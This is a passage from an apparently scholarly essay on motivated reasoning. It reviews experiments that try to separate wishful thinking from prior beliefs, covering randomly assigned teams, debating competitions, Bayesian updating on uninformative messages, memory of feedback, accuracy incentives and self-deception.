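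A defender of the cognitive explanation could say that each set of students already believed the other team was dirty. That would explain how they saw the film, but explaining every conflict this way would require each group to have formed its flattering belief about itself without motivated reasoning. Levy's answer, that people mostly hear from their own side, may be enough for nations and parties. It works less well for the unclear ballot marks and for an experiment by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay that Williams cites, in which people's views on whether climate change was real depended on whether the proposed remedy suited their party.

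Williams also asks why anyone who wanted the truth would trust openly slanted sources, when people are generally good at spotting unreliable ones. A later experiment makes this less puzzling. In *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), participants at first favoured information from their own party, but with outside feedback they learned to trust credible sources from either side. They learned less well when they were less sure how reliable a source was. If so, some partisan trust is a first guess that people would correct if they had feedback. Such feedback is scarce in ordinary politics, so an honest reader could keep trusting a slanted newspaper for decades.

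The appeal to simplicity is weaker than it looks. Both sides accept that partisans start with different beliefs, read different news and make careless mistakes. Williams has to add a motive to these causes, which is worth doing only if the motive explains something they don't. The ballot marks and the remedies for climate change are good candidates, but differing opinions about the economy are not, because the other causes alone could produce them.

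Williams's theory may also explain too much. If partisans reason like press secretaries, they concede facts that everyone can see and dispute the rest, so the theory can account both for those who change their minds and for those who don't. Hutmacher and colleagues describe the same difficulty with memory. Forgetting an awkward fact about a favourite politician would be a sign of motivated reasoning, but so would remembering it in order to have an excuse ready. An experiment is a weak test of a theory if either result would support it.

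Williams does make some predictions that could fail. For example, reminding people of their party should change how they think, and partisans should apply a principle only when it helps their side. The early results are mixed. Little and Nunnari found no sign of a motive when people learned which party backed a proposal, but they did find one when people had to argue for a side.

Williams gives good reason to think that motives affect political opinion. He can't say how much, because the bias would run in the same direction whether wishes caused a tenth of the gap between two parties or nine tenths of it.

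## Which experiments can separate a wish from a prior belief?

Experimenters can randomly assign small stakes, such as a team to support or a side to argue, so that the groups don't start with different beliefs. They can't randomly assign larger stakes, such as owning a hardware shop, to see whether owners judge their shops more kindly than other people do. In such cases, they can sometimes control the evidence tightly enough to know how an unbiased person would respond to it.

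### Teams assigned at random

*Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,411 American online workers, that gave people a new loyalty. *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the procedure used with more than 600 of them. Participants took a fake personality test, similar to a BuzzFeed quiz, that appeared to place them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The researchers had actually assigned the teams at random. Participants then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true.

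Members of Team Spain knew no more about Spain, on average, than members of Team Greece. Even so, people accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily than statements that flattered the other.

To measure this readiness, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for believing something false. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* calls accepting a true statement a hit and accepting a false one a false alarm. A person may have many false alarms because she has low truth sensitivity, meaning she can't tell true statements from false ones, so she will also reject many true ones. Or she may tell them apart well enough but have a low acceptance threshold, meaning she accepts almost anything. If her threshold is lower for statements that suit her side, she has a myside bias.

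Suppose we could score how convincing each statement seems to a member of Team Spain. False statements average 0 and true ones average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. She calls a statement true if it scores above her threshold, which is 0.3 for statements that favour Spain and 0.7 for statements that favour Greece.

| Statement favours | Her threshold | True statements she accepts | False statements she accepts |
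|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.3 | 76% | 38% |
| Greece | 0.7 | 62% | 24% |

A researcher sees only the last two columns, but she can work backwards from them. Let $H$ be the share of true statements that a person accepts and $F$ the share of false ones, and let $z$ convert a share into the matching position on a normal curve. Sensitivity $d'$ and threshold $c$ are then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

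$d'$ is 1 in both rows, so she is equally good at telling true from false whichever country a statement favours. The threshold $c$, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, is −0.2 for Spain and 0.2 for Greece. This bias hardly affects her total score. She gets 68.8% of the statements right, and would get 69.1% with her threshold at the midpoint, 0.5, for both countries. An experimenter who only counted correct answers could easily miss the bias.

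Real partisans also differ mainly in their thresholds for judging a statement true. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, participants believed politicians' statements more when the statements matched their own politics (an effect size of about 0.66), but their ability to tell true from false improved by only about 0.08. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* likewise reports that people judged headlines true more often when the headlines fitted their ideology, but were no better at telling which were true.

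A lower threshold for calling a statement true doesn't by itself show a wish. Suppose a Democrat honestly expects 55% of the statements that suit Democrats to be true, and 45% of those that suit Republicans. To get as many right as she can, she should set her threshold at 0.3 for the first group and 0.7 for the second, the same as the member of Team Spain. Signal detection can therefore measure a partisan's bias precisely but can't show whether it comes from a wish or a prior belief. Randomly assigned teams can separate the two, because nobody had a reason to think that joining Team Spain made its statements more likely to be true.

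Some explanations that don't involve a motive remain. A participant may think of Spanish painters and footballers more easily than Greek ones because a quiz has just linked her personality with Spain, and this may make statements about Spanish achievements sound more plausible. She may also have given the answers she thought the researchers expected, or favored Spain without believing what she said.

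It is also unclear how far the result applies to politics. Coppock, Green and Porter (2026) tried to change people's real party loyalties by randomly assigning them to see videos or receive mail, and they blame their failures partly on how entrenched those loyalties are. A lifelong loyalty may bias people far more than one that began with a quiz. But partisans may know their favourite subjects well enough that questions about them leave less room for bias than a question about Greek Nobel laureates.

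### Arguing for an assigned side

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and her colleagues assigned pairs of people to play the plaintiff and defendant in an imaginary lawsuit. Both read the same case file, then said what settlement would be fair and predicted what a judge would award. Some pairs learned their roles before they read the file, and the others learned them afterwards.

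Pairs who knew their roles while reading gave answers that were further apart than those of pairs who learned their roles afterward. Everyone had a role by the time they answered, so if people had only been shading their answers to help their own side, both groups would have done it equally. The extra gap must therefore have arisen while they were reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded that people evaluate the information selectively, and that the resulting disagreement is an important reason why negotiations fail.

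Other experiments gave people a reason to think well of themselves. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) gave 288 people in Munich 15 puzzles from an intelligence test and ranked them in groups of four. They then told half the participants that other participants would soon interview them, and that they could win €15 by convincing an interviewer they had finished in the top two. The other half heard nothing about interviews at this point. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, and could win €3 for an accurate answer.

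People who expected an interview were more confident than those who did not, although both groups had taken the same test and nobody would see their answers. In a follow-up experiment, the effect was stronger among people who thought confidence would make them more persuasive. The economists found no sign that the effect came from wanting to lie with a clearer conscience or to look consistent. They also used noisy feedback to vary people's confidence at random, and interviewers gave the more confident people higher ratings, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same tendency among people who expected to persuade others. These people also looked for information about their performance in ways likely to bring good news.

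The participants described so far were playing a game that the experimenters had invented. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) instead studied 473 people at four international debating competitions, where the rules already assign sides at random. Debaters learn the motion and their side, then have 15 minutes to prepare without doing research. Just before the debaters spoke, the economists asked them how likely certain statements were to be true. For the motion that the House regrets the European Union's introduction of free movement, one statement was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone.

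At the start of the competitions, before anyone knew the motions, the two sides held the same beliefs. After the 15 minutes, debaters were about 7 percentage points more likely than their opponents to believe facts that helped their own side. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win, a prediction that had nothing to do with their own skill. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 5 points. Debaters with more than the median experience showed roughly half the effect on factual beliefs but the same effect on confidence.

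Schwardmann and colleagues compared these effects with those of earlier experiments in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. With an effect of 0.3, the average answer from people who have a side would be higher than about 62% of the answers from people who don't.

| Experiment | Belief that the experimenters measured | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* | Fair settlement | 1.09 |
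| | Judge's award | 0.93 |
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, as published in 2019 | Own rank in an intelligence test | 0.31 |
| Soldà and colleagues | Own number of correct answers | 0.11 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Facts that help the debater's side | 0.26 |
| | Strength of the debater's side | 0.23 |

The early estimates were probably too large, because journals prefer striking results and experimenters choose cases that leave both sides something to argue about. When Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the lawsuit experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), they found effects of 0.65 and 0.39. The debaters' effects also varied widely from motion to motion.

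Earlier beliefs can't explain any of this, since the sides were assigned at random. But that doesn't show that people believed what they wished to be true. A debater who has to defend a motion spends her 15 minutes collecting arguments for it. Before the online debates, 57% of the arguments that debaters could think of favoured their own side. If a debater then judges the motion by the arguments she remembers, and forgets that she was collecting them for one side, she will overrate it even if she'd be happy to see it fail. Schwardmann and colleagues found evidence that this is part of the explanation. The plaintiff reading her file and the contestant thinking about her interview may have made the same mistake.

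As in Anderson and Slusher's two steps, the motive comes first and ordinary reasoning follows. Whether this is motivated reasoning depends on whether wanting to argue for a conclusion counts as wanting the conclusion. For Williams it does, because his partisans are advocates before they are believers. Pennycook might reasonably reply that a debater who doesn't correct for the effect of her own preparation is just being lazy.

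### Messages with nothing to learn

Thaler controlled the evidence rather than people's party affiliations. In June 2018, he asked about a thousand Americans factual questions with numerical answers. For one question, he told them that the murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked what it was in 2016. He assumed that Democrats would want the answer to be low and Republicans would want it to be high.

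Participants gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs. If a participant said 50, the computer told her either that the answer was greater than 50 or that it was less. The message came from a source chosen at random, either "True News," whose messages were always true, or "Fake News," whose messages were always false. She then estimated how likely it was that the message came from True News.

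She has no basis for preferring either source. If the message says "greater", then either True News sent it and the answer is above 50, or Fake News sent it and the answer is below 50. If she thinks the two sources are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{True News} \mid \text{"greater"}) = \frac{0.5 \times P(\text{above } 50)}{0.5 \times P(\text{above } 50) + 0.5 \times P(\text{below } 50)}.$$

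By her own account, both probabilities on the right are a half, so the answer is a half, and the calculation for "less" gives the same result. It doesn't matter whether she is a Republican who started with a high guess or a Democrat who started with a low one, because the message always refers to her own guess. Nor does it matter if she tends to change her mind too slowly, since the message gives her no reason to change it.

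But on average, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6. The difference appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Compared with messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, participants trusted welcome messages about 4 points more and unwelcome ones about 5 points less. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

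People also trusted Fake News more than True News on political topics, by 6 points. This follows from the design. If someone's guess is too high, the true message is that the answer is less than the guess, and the false message is that it is greater. People's guesses tend to be wrong in the direction they would like, so false messages tend to push them further that way.

Thaler's test relies on people reporting their median correctly, and even a small error would matter. Suppose a Republican guesses slightly below her real median, so that she thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the murder rate is above her guess. By the same formula, she should think "greater" is 54.5% likely to be true and "less" 45.5%, a 9-point gap without motivated reasoning. If partisans on both sides moved their first guesses slightly towards the middle, perhaps to avoid looking partisan, honest Bayesians could produce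 the whole result.

Thaler considered several versions of this objection. The gap did not appear on neutral questions, as it should have if people generally drifted towards an average answer. People whose guesses lay exactly halfway between their own upper and lower bounds showed about the same gap as others. People also spent as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones, around 15 seconds, so they don't seem to have thought harder about either. He also paid people for accurate guesses. People may still have moderated their guesses only on political questions, but this seems less likely than a motive causing the gap.

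This test would miss some wishes. If a wish shifts someone's beliefs once, by a fixed amount, as in Little's proof, her median already includes the shift and she will trust both messages equally. Thaler's result therefore suggests that a wish can affect beliefs again each time a message reminds people of it. This would help to explain how partisans can move further apart after uninformative news. In the experiment, people who gave a second guess were more likely to follow a message if it took them further from the average participant's answer.

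### Good news and bad news

The noisy feedback in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment was a coloured ball drawn by a computer. If a participant was in the top two of her group, the ball came from an urn with 15 black balls and 5 red ones. Otherwise, it came from an urn with 15 red and 5 black. A black ball was therefore three times as likely for someone in the top two as for someone who wasn't, and the reverse was true of a red ball.

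Many economists have used feedback of this kind to compare how people respond to good and bad news about themselves. The researcher records what each person believed beforehand, and she knows how strong the evidence is because she filled the urns. A participant who starts 60% sure that she is in the top two has odds of 1.5 to 1. A black ball should raise them to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, and a red ball should lower them to 1 to 2, or 33%. A red ball is three times as likely for someone outside the top two as for someone in it. If she gives black balls their full weight but treats a red ball as only about 1.75 times as likely, she will be about 46% sure after bad news.

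Studies disagree on whether people change their minds more after good news than after bad. Thaler lists three that found this pattern, by Möbius and colleagues, Eil and Rao, and Charness and Dave, and five that did not, by Ertac, Kuhnen, Buser and colleagues, Coutts, and Barron. He argues that people in these experiments respond too little to any news, which hides the smaller effect of a wish.

What people wish for may also matter. Barron (2021) tested whether people favour good news when only money is at stake, and found no evidence that they do. On average, they updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. *Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2021) cites several similar null results, as well as another experiment by Thaler in which people did not favour cheerful beliefs unrelated to their self-image. If wishes worked simply by making pleasant things seem likelier, money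 should have worked as well as flattery. But some of the studies that found no bias concerned people's own abilities, so self-image doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

Even the positive results may come from expectations rather than wishes, as Bem suggested of the self-serving bias. Someone who thinks well of herself and habitually dismisses contradictory evidence will seem to dismiss bad news because it is bad. By measuring her starting belief, a researcher can work out how far she ought to move, but not why she moved less. To show that a wish was responsible, the researcher also needs to ask a matching question in which she has no stake and find that the asymmetry disappears.

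### What people remember later

People may accept bad news when they hear it but forget much of it later. Florian Zimmermann tested this in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020). He told people how they had done on an intelligence test compared with others, then asked some of them about their performance straight away and others a month later. Those asked straight away had taken both good and bad feedback into account. Among those asked a month later, good feedback still raised people's opinions of their performance, but much of the effect of bad feedback had gone. People also had more trouble recalling bad feedback.

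If this pattern is general, it could explain some of the disagreement about good and bad news. An experimenter who asks people as soon as the ball has been drawn will find them reasonable, because they haven't yet had time to forget. Thaler cautions that experiments on memory can't show that people distort news when they first hear it.

Later studies have looked at which part of a memory people lose. In Hagenbach, Jacquemet and Sternal (2025), *The motivated memory of noise*, people received a message about their intelligence that might be wrong. The researchers reminded everyone of the message, so no one could forget it, but reminded only some of them how reliable it was. Without that second reminder, people who had received bad news remembered the message as less reliable than it was. Schwardmann and colleagues also cite a field study by Huffman and others, in which managers misremembered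 their past performance in a way that kept them overconfident.

Ordinary forgetting would weaken memories of good and bad feedback alike, so it can't explain these results. But people also partly reconstruct their memories. A woman who has always done well in exams may remember a good result because it fits her record and forget a bad one because it doesn't, whether or not the bad result bothers her. Zimmermann found that the bias shrank when he paid people for accurate beliefs, which suggests that at least some of them could still recall the bad feedback if they tried. Bénabou and Tirole would predict this, but it could also happen if people were merely careless, since money would make them search their memories harder.

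### Reminding people of their values

Barron, Becker and Huck studied wishes that people already had, and varied only how much people were thinking about those wishes. In January 2020, they asked a representative sample of 1,500 Americans about factual claims, such as that animals feel less pain than humans and that all countries benefit from the free movement of labour. Some participants first said how far they agreed with related moral statements, such as that it is wrong to eat animals. Others started with the factual questions.

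Answering the moral questions first barely changed the average answer. But when the researchers divided people by party, as planned, they found that people on the left and right had each moved towards their own party's usual view. The movement was nearly as large as the gap between left and right among those who had not seen the moral questions. These questions contained no facts, so an orthodox Bayesian would have learned nothing from them.

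Two other groups in the experiment didn't change their beliefs. One group knew they would be asked to give to charities working on the same issues, so it would have been convenient to believe that the charities' cause was weak. The other knew that a stranger would see their answers before deciding whether to donate. The second group's result seems to conflict with the interviews in Munich, where an audience did make people more confident. Perhaps people have a stronger motive to believe in themselves when talking face to face for a €15 prize than to change their minds about animals when a stranger's donation is at stake.

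A person who has just said whether eating animals is wrong may remember what she has heard from people who agree with her, including the facts they rely on. She would then move towards her party because it supplied her information. This explanation works better for values than for Team Spain, because Americans have had years to hear their own side's case on abortion and migration. Randomizing the moral questions does not randomize the beliefs they bring to mind.

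### Do people believe what they say?

All these experiments depend on what people tell the researcher, and some of the apparent bias may come from people supporting their side rather than saying what they believe. A football fan who says the referee was wrong to call a foul may know that the call was right.

Thaler paid participants only a little for accuracy. An undecided participant who reports 60% instead of 50% loses one expected point out of a hundred on the question, which is worth at most a cent. He argues that participants were sincere, since some were allowed a second guess and moved towards their party again. Someone who only wanted to cheer for her party would already have done so in her first guess. This argument is reasonable, but someone who enjoys cheering might do so in both guesses.

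The direct test is to pay people for accurate answers. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2024) summarised 20 politically charged findings from academic journals in short messages and reversed half of them. It used findings that hardly anyone would have heard of, because earlier studies had mostly used claims that the media had already discussed. Money can easily stop people from denying an obvious truth, but when the truth isn't obvious, they have to decide for themselves what to believe.

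In the first of three experiments, 350 liberals and conservatives marked each message to share if they believed it or discard if they didn't. Half received a flat fee. The others also gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. Without the bonus, people judged 68% of the true messages that suited their politics to be true, and 40% of those that didn't. With the bonus, they judged 66% and 47% to be true. Overall, the bonus reduced the partisan difference by about a third.

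The same percentages can be put through the formulas from signal detection, treating each group's average as if it were one person's answers:

| | Sensitivity, welcome messages | Sensitivity, unwelcome messages | Threshold, welcome messages | Threshold, unwelcome messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0.42 | 0.38 | −0.26 | 0.45 |
| Paid for accuracy | 0.61 | 0.58 | −0.10 | 0.38 |

The gap between the thresholds fell from 0.71 to 0.48, which looks like less cheering, but people also became better at telling true messages from false ones, whichever side a message suited. Dropping a pretense would produce this improvement only if people had been hiding what they knew. They may also have thought harder or looked things up when they could earn money, which Stein and colleagues can't completely rule out. So the third of the gap that disappeared was not all insincerity, and some of it may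 have been carelessness.

Ten cents is a small bonus, so a second experiment with 402 people raised it to $1.50 for each message. The partisan difference fell by only 22%. The average participant lost about $7.20 through mistakes, or 57% of the bonus they could have earned.

In the third experiment, 592 people could call a message false without risking any money. In one version, they won 50 cents for correctly calling a message true and lost $1.50 for doing so wrongly, so they could expect to gain by calling it true only if they were more than 75% sure. If partisans had used their politics only to break ties, they should have stopped doing so here. But between half and three quarters of the partisan difference remained, depending on the messages and the rules. Stein and colleagues conclude that many people held these beliefs with confidence.

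Stein and colleagues have good evidence that most of the difference was sincere, at least for claims that nobody had seen before. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the difference was motivated, since participants may have relied on related claims they had encountered earlier. A liberal and a conservative who had honestly read different newspapers for 20 years would also disagree about a new finding, and a bonus wouldn't make them agree.

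To rule out pretence and earlier beliefs, an experiment has to pay for accuracy and assign the motive at random. The debating study did both. At the two online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly offered a prize of either €5 or €50 for accurate answers. The larger prize did not shrink the gap in factual beliefs between the two sides. The gap in confidence fell from about 9 points to 5, but this could have been chance. Debaters' expected winnings on each €50 question were about €2 lower than those of the judges, who had answered the same questions without having to argue for either side. The judges had also predicted that debaters would come to believe their own side, and had overestimated how much debaters' factual beliefs would shift. The debaters came from the same community and could presumably have predicted this too, but their beliefs still shifted.

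## What happens to biased belief when a question is made harder or vaguer?

To test whether wishes influence beliefs more when a question is harder, researchers have to make the question harder or vaguer while people go on wanting the same answer. Assigning teams at random or paying for accuracy can separate the effect of a wish from that of a prior belief, but neither shows whether the wish's effect grows with difficulty.

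### Vague words and exact figures

In 1989 the psychologists David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg asked students to compare themselves with their classmates on various traits. The students tended to place themselves well above average on traits that can mean many things, such as being sophisticated or sensitive. They were more modest about traits with a narrower meaning, such as being punctual or well read. Their ratings also depended on how many criteria the psychologists let them use.

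If the students were flattering themselves, a vague word gave them more ways to do it, but they could have reached the same ratings honestly. Suppose the shop owner thinks a good shopkeeper knows her customers by name, and the butcher next door thinks a good shopkeeper keeps tidy books. If she knows her customers better than most shopkeepers do, and his books are tidier than most, both are above average by their own definitions. They may have chosen those definitions because they wanted to think well of themselves, but people also tend to get good at what they think matters.

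Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer controlled both the wish and the vagueness in *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010). They started from the difference between causing something and noticing it. A woman who holds a thermometer over a kettle can make it read 40 degrees, but she learns nothing about the room's temperature because she produced the reading herself. Similarly, someone who speeds up because she has heard that clever people are fast learns nothing about how clever she is. To take comfort from her speed, she has to treat it as something she merely noticed.

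In four experiments, people tracked dots on a screen as quickly as they could. The researchers told some of them that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. They gave feedback on performance in either vague terms or precise values, and people deceived themselves only when it was vague. Someone who reads that her time fell from 9.2 seconds to 7.8 can hardly miss that she pushed herself, but someone who reads only that she was "fast" can more easily conclude that she is naturally quick.

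This is close to an ideal test because the researchers controlled both what speed meant and how exact the feedback was. People's earlier opinions of their intelligence can't easily explain why only one kind of feedback produced self-deception. But all four experiments used the same small task, and exact figures may also have reminded people that someone was measuring them.

In these experiments the wording mattered, but how informative the feedback was made no difference. In the model of Cefala and colleagues, by contrast, a wish gains influence as the evidence gets weaker. Vagueness and weak evidence often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. The owner's accounts are strong evidence about her shop, but she can still sum them up vaguely as "trade was steady" instead of stating the loss.

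### Harder topics

Cefala and colleagues tested how a question's difficulty affects beliefs about subjects that divide voters. In 2023 they surveyed 3,682 people, split roughly equally between Austria, Germany and the UK, in samples that closely matched each country's population. Participants answered 16 two-choice questions: four about immigration, four about climate and the environment, four about science and public health, two about inequality and two about neutral subjects, such as the height of the tallest man on record. One question in the UK was whether Muslims make up more than 20% of the population (they don't). Another was whether sea levels rose by 8 or 18 centimetres between 1993 and 2019 (8). Participants earned a euro or a pound for each right answer to two questions picked at random.

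Later in the survey, participants gave their opinions on each topic. The researchers counted someone as having a side on a topic only if none of her opinions on it favored the other side. Within each topic, the right answer favored one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, so someone on either side who always gave the answer she liked would get half of them right.

The researchers measured motivated reasoning as the difference between people's scores on welcome and unwelcome truths. The main analysis left out people who finished in under ten minutes or took more than two hours. The 3,112 remaining people who had a side on at least one topic were right about 58% of the time when the truth was welcome and about 40% of the time, worse than chance, when it was unwelcome, a difference of 18 percentage points. People without a side on a topic scored in between.

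Cefala and colleagues' quiz was hard, with an average score of 8.1 out of 16. Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat had earlier given Americans a much easier quiz about political news and estimated a difference of only about 2 points. Using a similar statistical model, Cefala and colleagues estimated a difference of 17 to 21 points. From comparisons like this, they conclude that harder subjects produce more motivated reasoning.

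But besides difficulty, the two quizzes differed in subject, country and how they sorted people into sides. Choosing people by their opinions on the question's topic picks out those most likely to give biased answers. When Cefala and colleagues instead sorted people by where they placed themselves on a left–right scale, the difference shrank. So part of the gap between 2 points and 18 may come from how the researchers chose the people to compare.

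The larger problem is that biased answers may come from prior beliefs rather than wishes. A man may oppose immigration partly because he wrongly thinks that more than a fifth of his neighbours are Muslim. His answer will then be wrong in a way that suits his opinion, even though the mistake came first. Cefala and colleagues say they are agnostic about how much of the bias comes from wishes and how much from prior beliefs. Making questions harder doesn't help to separate the two, because people also rely more on prior beliefs when the evidence is weak.

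Low scores are also a poor measure of how hard a question is. Someone guessing between two answers will be right half the time, but only 16% of participants knew that extreme poverty in the world had fallen substantially over the past 25 years. The survey classed 52% of participants as thinking inequality too high, and the wrong answer suited them. But even if everyone who answered correctly came from the other 48%, two thirds of that group still got it wrong. Something other than a wish to believe the wrong answer must have misled them, perhaps news coverage that reports famines but not slow improvements.

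One question comes closer to isolating the effect of difficulty. It asked whether Muhammad was the most popular name for newborn boys in several regions of England in 2020 (it was). British participants were 32 points more likely than Germans to know this, presumably because they had seen it in their newspapers. Researchers could compare how much the answers of opponents and supporters of immigration differ in each country. This would vary the difficulty while keeping the question the same, although British and German opponents might hold their opinions for different reasons.

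Participants then retook the quiz with a report on each question that they knew was right 75% of the time. Someone who had been guessing should have switched whenever the report disagreed with her, which would have raised her score to about 12. People switched only 31% of the time, and the average score rose to 9.3. They were 3.6 percentage points less likely to give up a welcome answer for an unwelcome one than to do the reverse. Everyone saw reports of the same quality, so Cefala and colleagues conclude that one-sided news can't be the whole explanation. That conclusion is fair, but someone who honestly thinks the welcome answer is more likely has a good reason to keep it. People's reluctance to change any answer was also far larger than their bias toward welcome ones.

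### Counting the same news twice

A question can be hard to reason about even when people have all the facts. One common mistake is to count the same news twice when two sources repeat each other. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) tested whether people are more likely to make this mistake when the news is good.

Participants took a five-minute intelligence test and estimated their chance of being in the top half. The computer then produced two reports on whether a participant was in the top half, each with a two-in-three chance of being right. An imaginary messenger, Ann, passed on one of them. A second imaginary messenger, Bob, was equally likely to pass on the same report or the other one, and didn't tell the participant which it was.

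Suppose a participant starts out 50% sure that she is in the top half, and both Ann and Bob tell her that she is. If Bob repeated Ann's report, the chance of two good messages was a half. If he passed on the other report, it was 5 in 18, because both reports would have to be good. So

$$P(\text{Bob repeated Ann} \mid \text{two good messages}) = \frac{\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{5}{18}} = \frac{9}{14} \approx 64\%.$$

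Participants generally underestimated this chance for both good and bad news. But their estimates were about 4 points lower when the news was good, so they treated good messages as more independent than bad ones.

An honest optimist would do something similar. Someone who starts out 60% sure that she is in the top half is less surprised by two separate good reports than by two separate bad ones. By the same arithmetic, she should think repetition 63% likely after two good messages and 66% likely after two bad ones. To allow for this, Bolte and Fan gave other participants the same problem about a ball that the computer drew from a set of 20. The share of "top" balls matched each person's estimate of her own chances, so the prior was about the same but nobody's pride was at stake. These participants showed no difference between good and bad messages, which makes wishful thinking the best explanation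 of the 4-point gap.

The 4-point difference had almost no effect on what people thought of themselves. After two good messages, a participant who thinks repetition 60% likely should put her chance of being in the top half only about half a point higher than one who thinks it 64% likely. Bolte and Fan found no significant difference in these final estimates, and suggest that their set-up may have been too simple to produce one. They varied the stake but kept the problem equally hard, so the experiment can't show whether a more complicated set of sources would have produced more bias. It does show that wanting something to be true can bias belief through a mistake people already make.

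### Questions that nobody will settle

How hard a question is also depends on whether people will ever find out that they were wrong. In Drobner's *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* (2020), 200 people in Munich took an intelligence test and estimated their rank in a group of four. Each then learned whether they had beaten one other member of the group, but not that person's rank. Just before this news, half the participants were told they would learn their true rank at the end, and the other half that they never would.

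Drobner calculated how far Bayes' rule required each person's estimate to move and compared that with how far the estimate actually moved. The table shows how much further people moved their estimates for each extra place the rule required.

| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| People who would never learn their rank | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| People who would learn it at the end | 0.53 | 0.65 |

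Despite the 0.08, people who would never learn their rank did respond to bad news. They lowered their estimate by about a third of a place, but the size of the change had almost nothing to do with how bad the news was for them. They were also the only group that played down the test. After bad news, they rated it less important for success at university and at work than people who had received good news did.

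Both halves of the experiment gave people the same evidence about their ranks and the same rewards for accuracy, and differed only in whether people expected to learn the truth. This makes the experiment more informative than a comparison of tracking with myth, where the stakes differ too. But the bias was small. People who would never learn their rank ended with an average estimate of 2.38, where Bayes' rule gave 2.42, and this difference could easily be chance. Each cell in the table is based on 50 people, and the difference between the two figures for bad news narrowly missed statistical significance.

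Drobner thinks this may help explain why earlier experiments on good and bad news disagree. Psychologists usually ask people about future events, such as getting a disease, which nobody can settle during the experiment. In 14 of the 15 such studies that Drobner lists, people responded more to good news than to bad. Economists usually ask about test scores, which the experimenter already knows, and their results are mixed. The one economist who told participants that they would learn their true score found that participants responded more to bad news. But the two kinds of study differ in many other ways, and most economists didn't tell participants whether they would learn their scores.

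Outside the laboratory, people also become less hopeful when they will soon learn the truth. Drobner cites research in which voters lowered their expectations for their candidate as election day drew near, and in which people became more pessimistic about a serious medical condition when they were going to learn their test result soon. The voters may have seen more accurate polls. New information less easily explains the patients' pessimism, because knowing when a result will arrive is no evidence of what it will be.

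People learn the answers to most real questions only after a delay. A shop owner, for example, will know in a year or two whether her shop has survived. In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2025), participants received noisy news about their rank on a test and learned their true rank four weeks later. They gave bad news less weight than good news, as Drobner's participants did when they expected never to find out. Those who thought the test mattered to their self-image also remembered the news in a self-serving way. Everyone waited the same length of time, so the effect of delay has to be judged by comparing this experiment with others. Still, expecting to learn the truth in a month doesn't seem to reduce the bias much.

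*Motivated Procrastination* (2024) is among the few experiments that directly varied the scope for motivated reasoning. Workers had four weeks to finish a tedious task of unknown length, and they were sure to learn eventually how long it was and to suffer some consequence. Workers given more scope for motivated reasoning became more optimistic about the effort ahead and acted on that belief by putting off more of the work. Their optimism came from what they remembered.

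### Acts that need an excuse

People also behave selfishly more often when they have a respectable excuse. In 2007 the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang offered some people a choice: six dollars for themselves and one for a stranger, or five dollars each. About three quarters chose the even split. Others saw only their own payoffs. They didn't know whether taking six dollars would leave the stranger with less, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. Nearly half didn't click, and far fewer people chose fairly than in the first group.

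In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2019) treat this experiment as the standard case of people avoiding information to keep an excuse. The question stayed hard only for people who chose not to click the button. They also cite a 1979 experiment in which people choosing where to watch a film were more likely to avoid sitting with a disabled person when the choice could pass as a preference for a different film. Neither experiment measured beliefs. Someone who doesn't click the button knows she lacks the information, and may not be deceiving herself.

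von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin, in *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, tried to get closer to self-deception. Students had to add and subtract long strings of numbers in their heads. The researchers warned them that a fault in the program would show the answer unless they pressed the space bar in time, and that nobody would know whether they had seen it. In one set of ten problems, students had ten seconds to press the bar, so anyone who saw an answer had plainly waited for it. In the other set, they had one second, so they could tell themselves that they had been too slow.

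| Experiment | Students | Answers seen, with ten seconds to press | Answers seen, with one second to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 3.97 out of 10 | 4.93 out of 10 |
| 2 | 52 | 3.10 out of 10 | 4.14 out of 10 |
| 3 | 143 | 2.39 out of 10 | 3.59 out of 10 |

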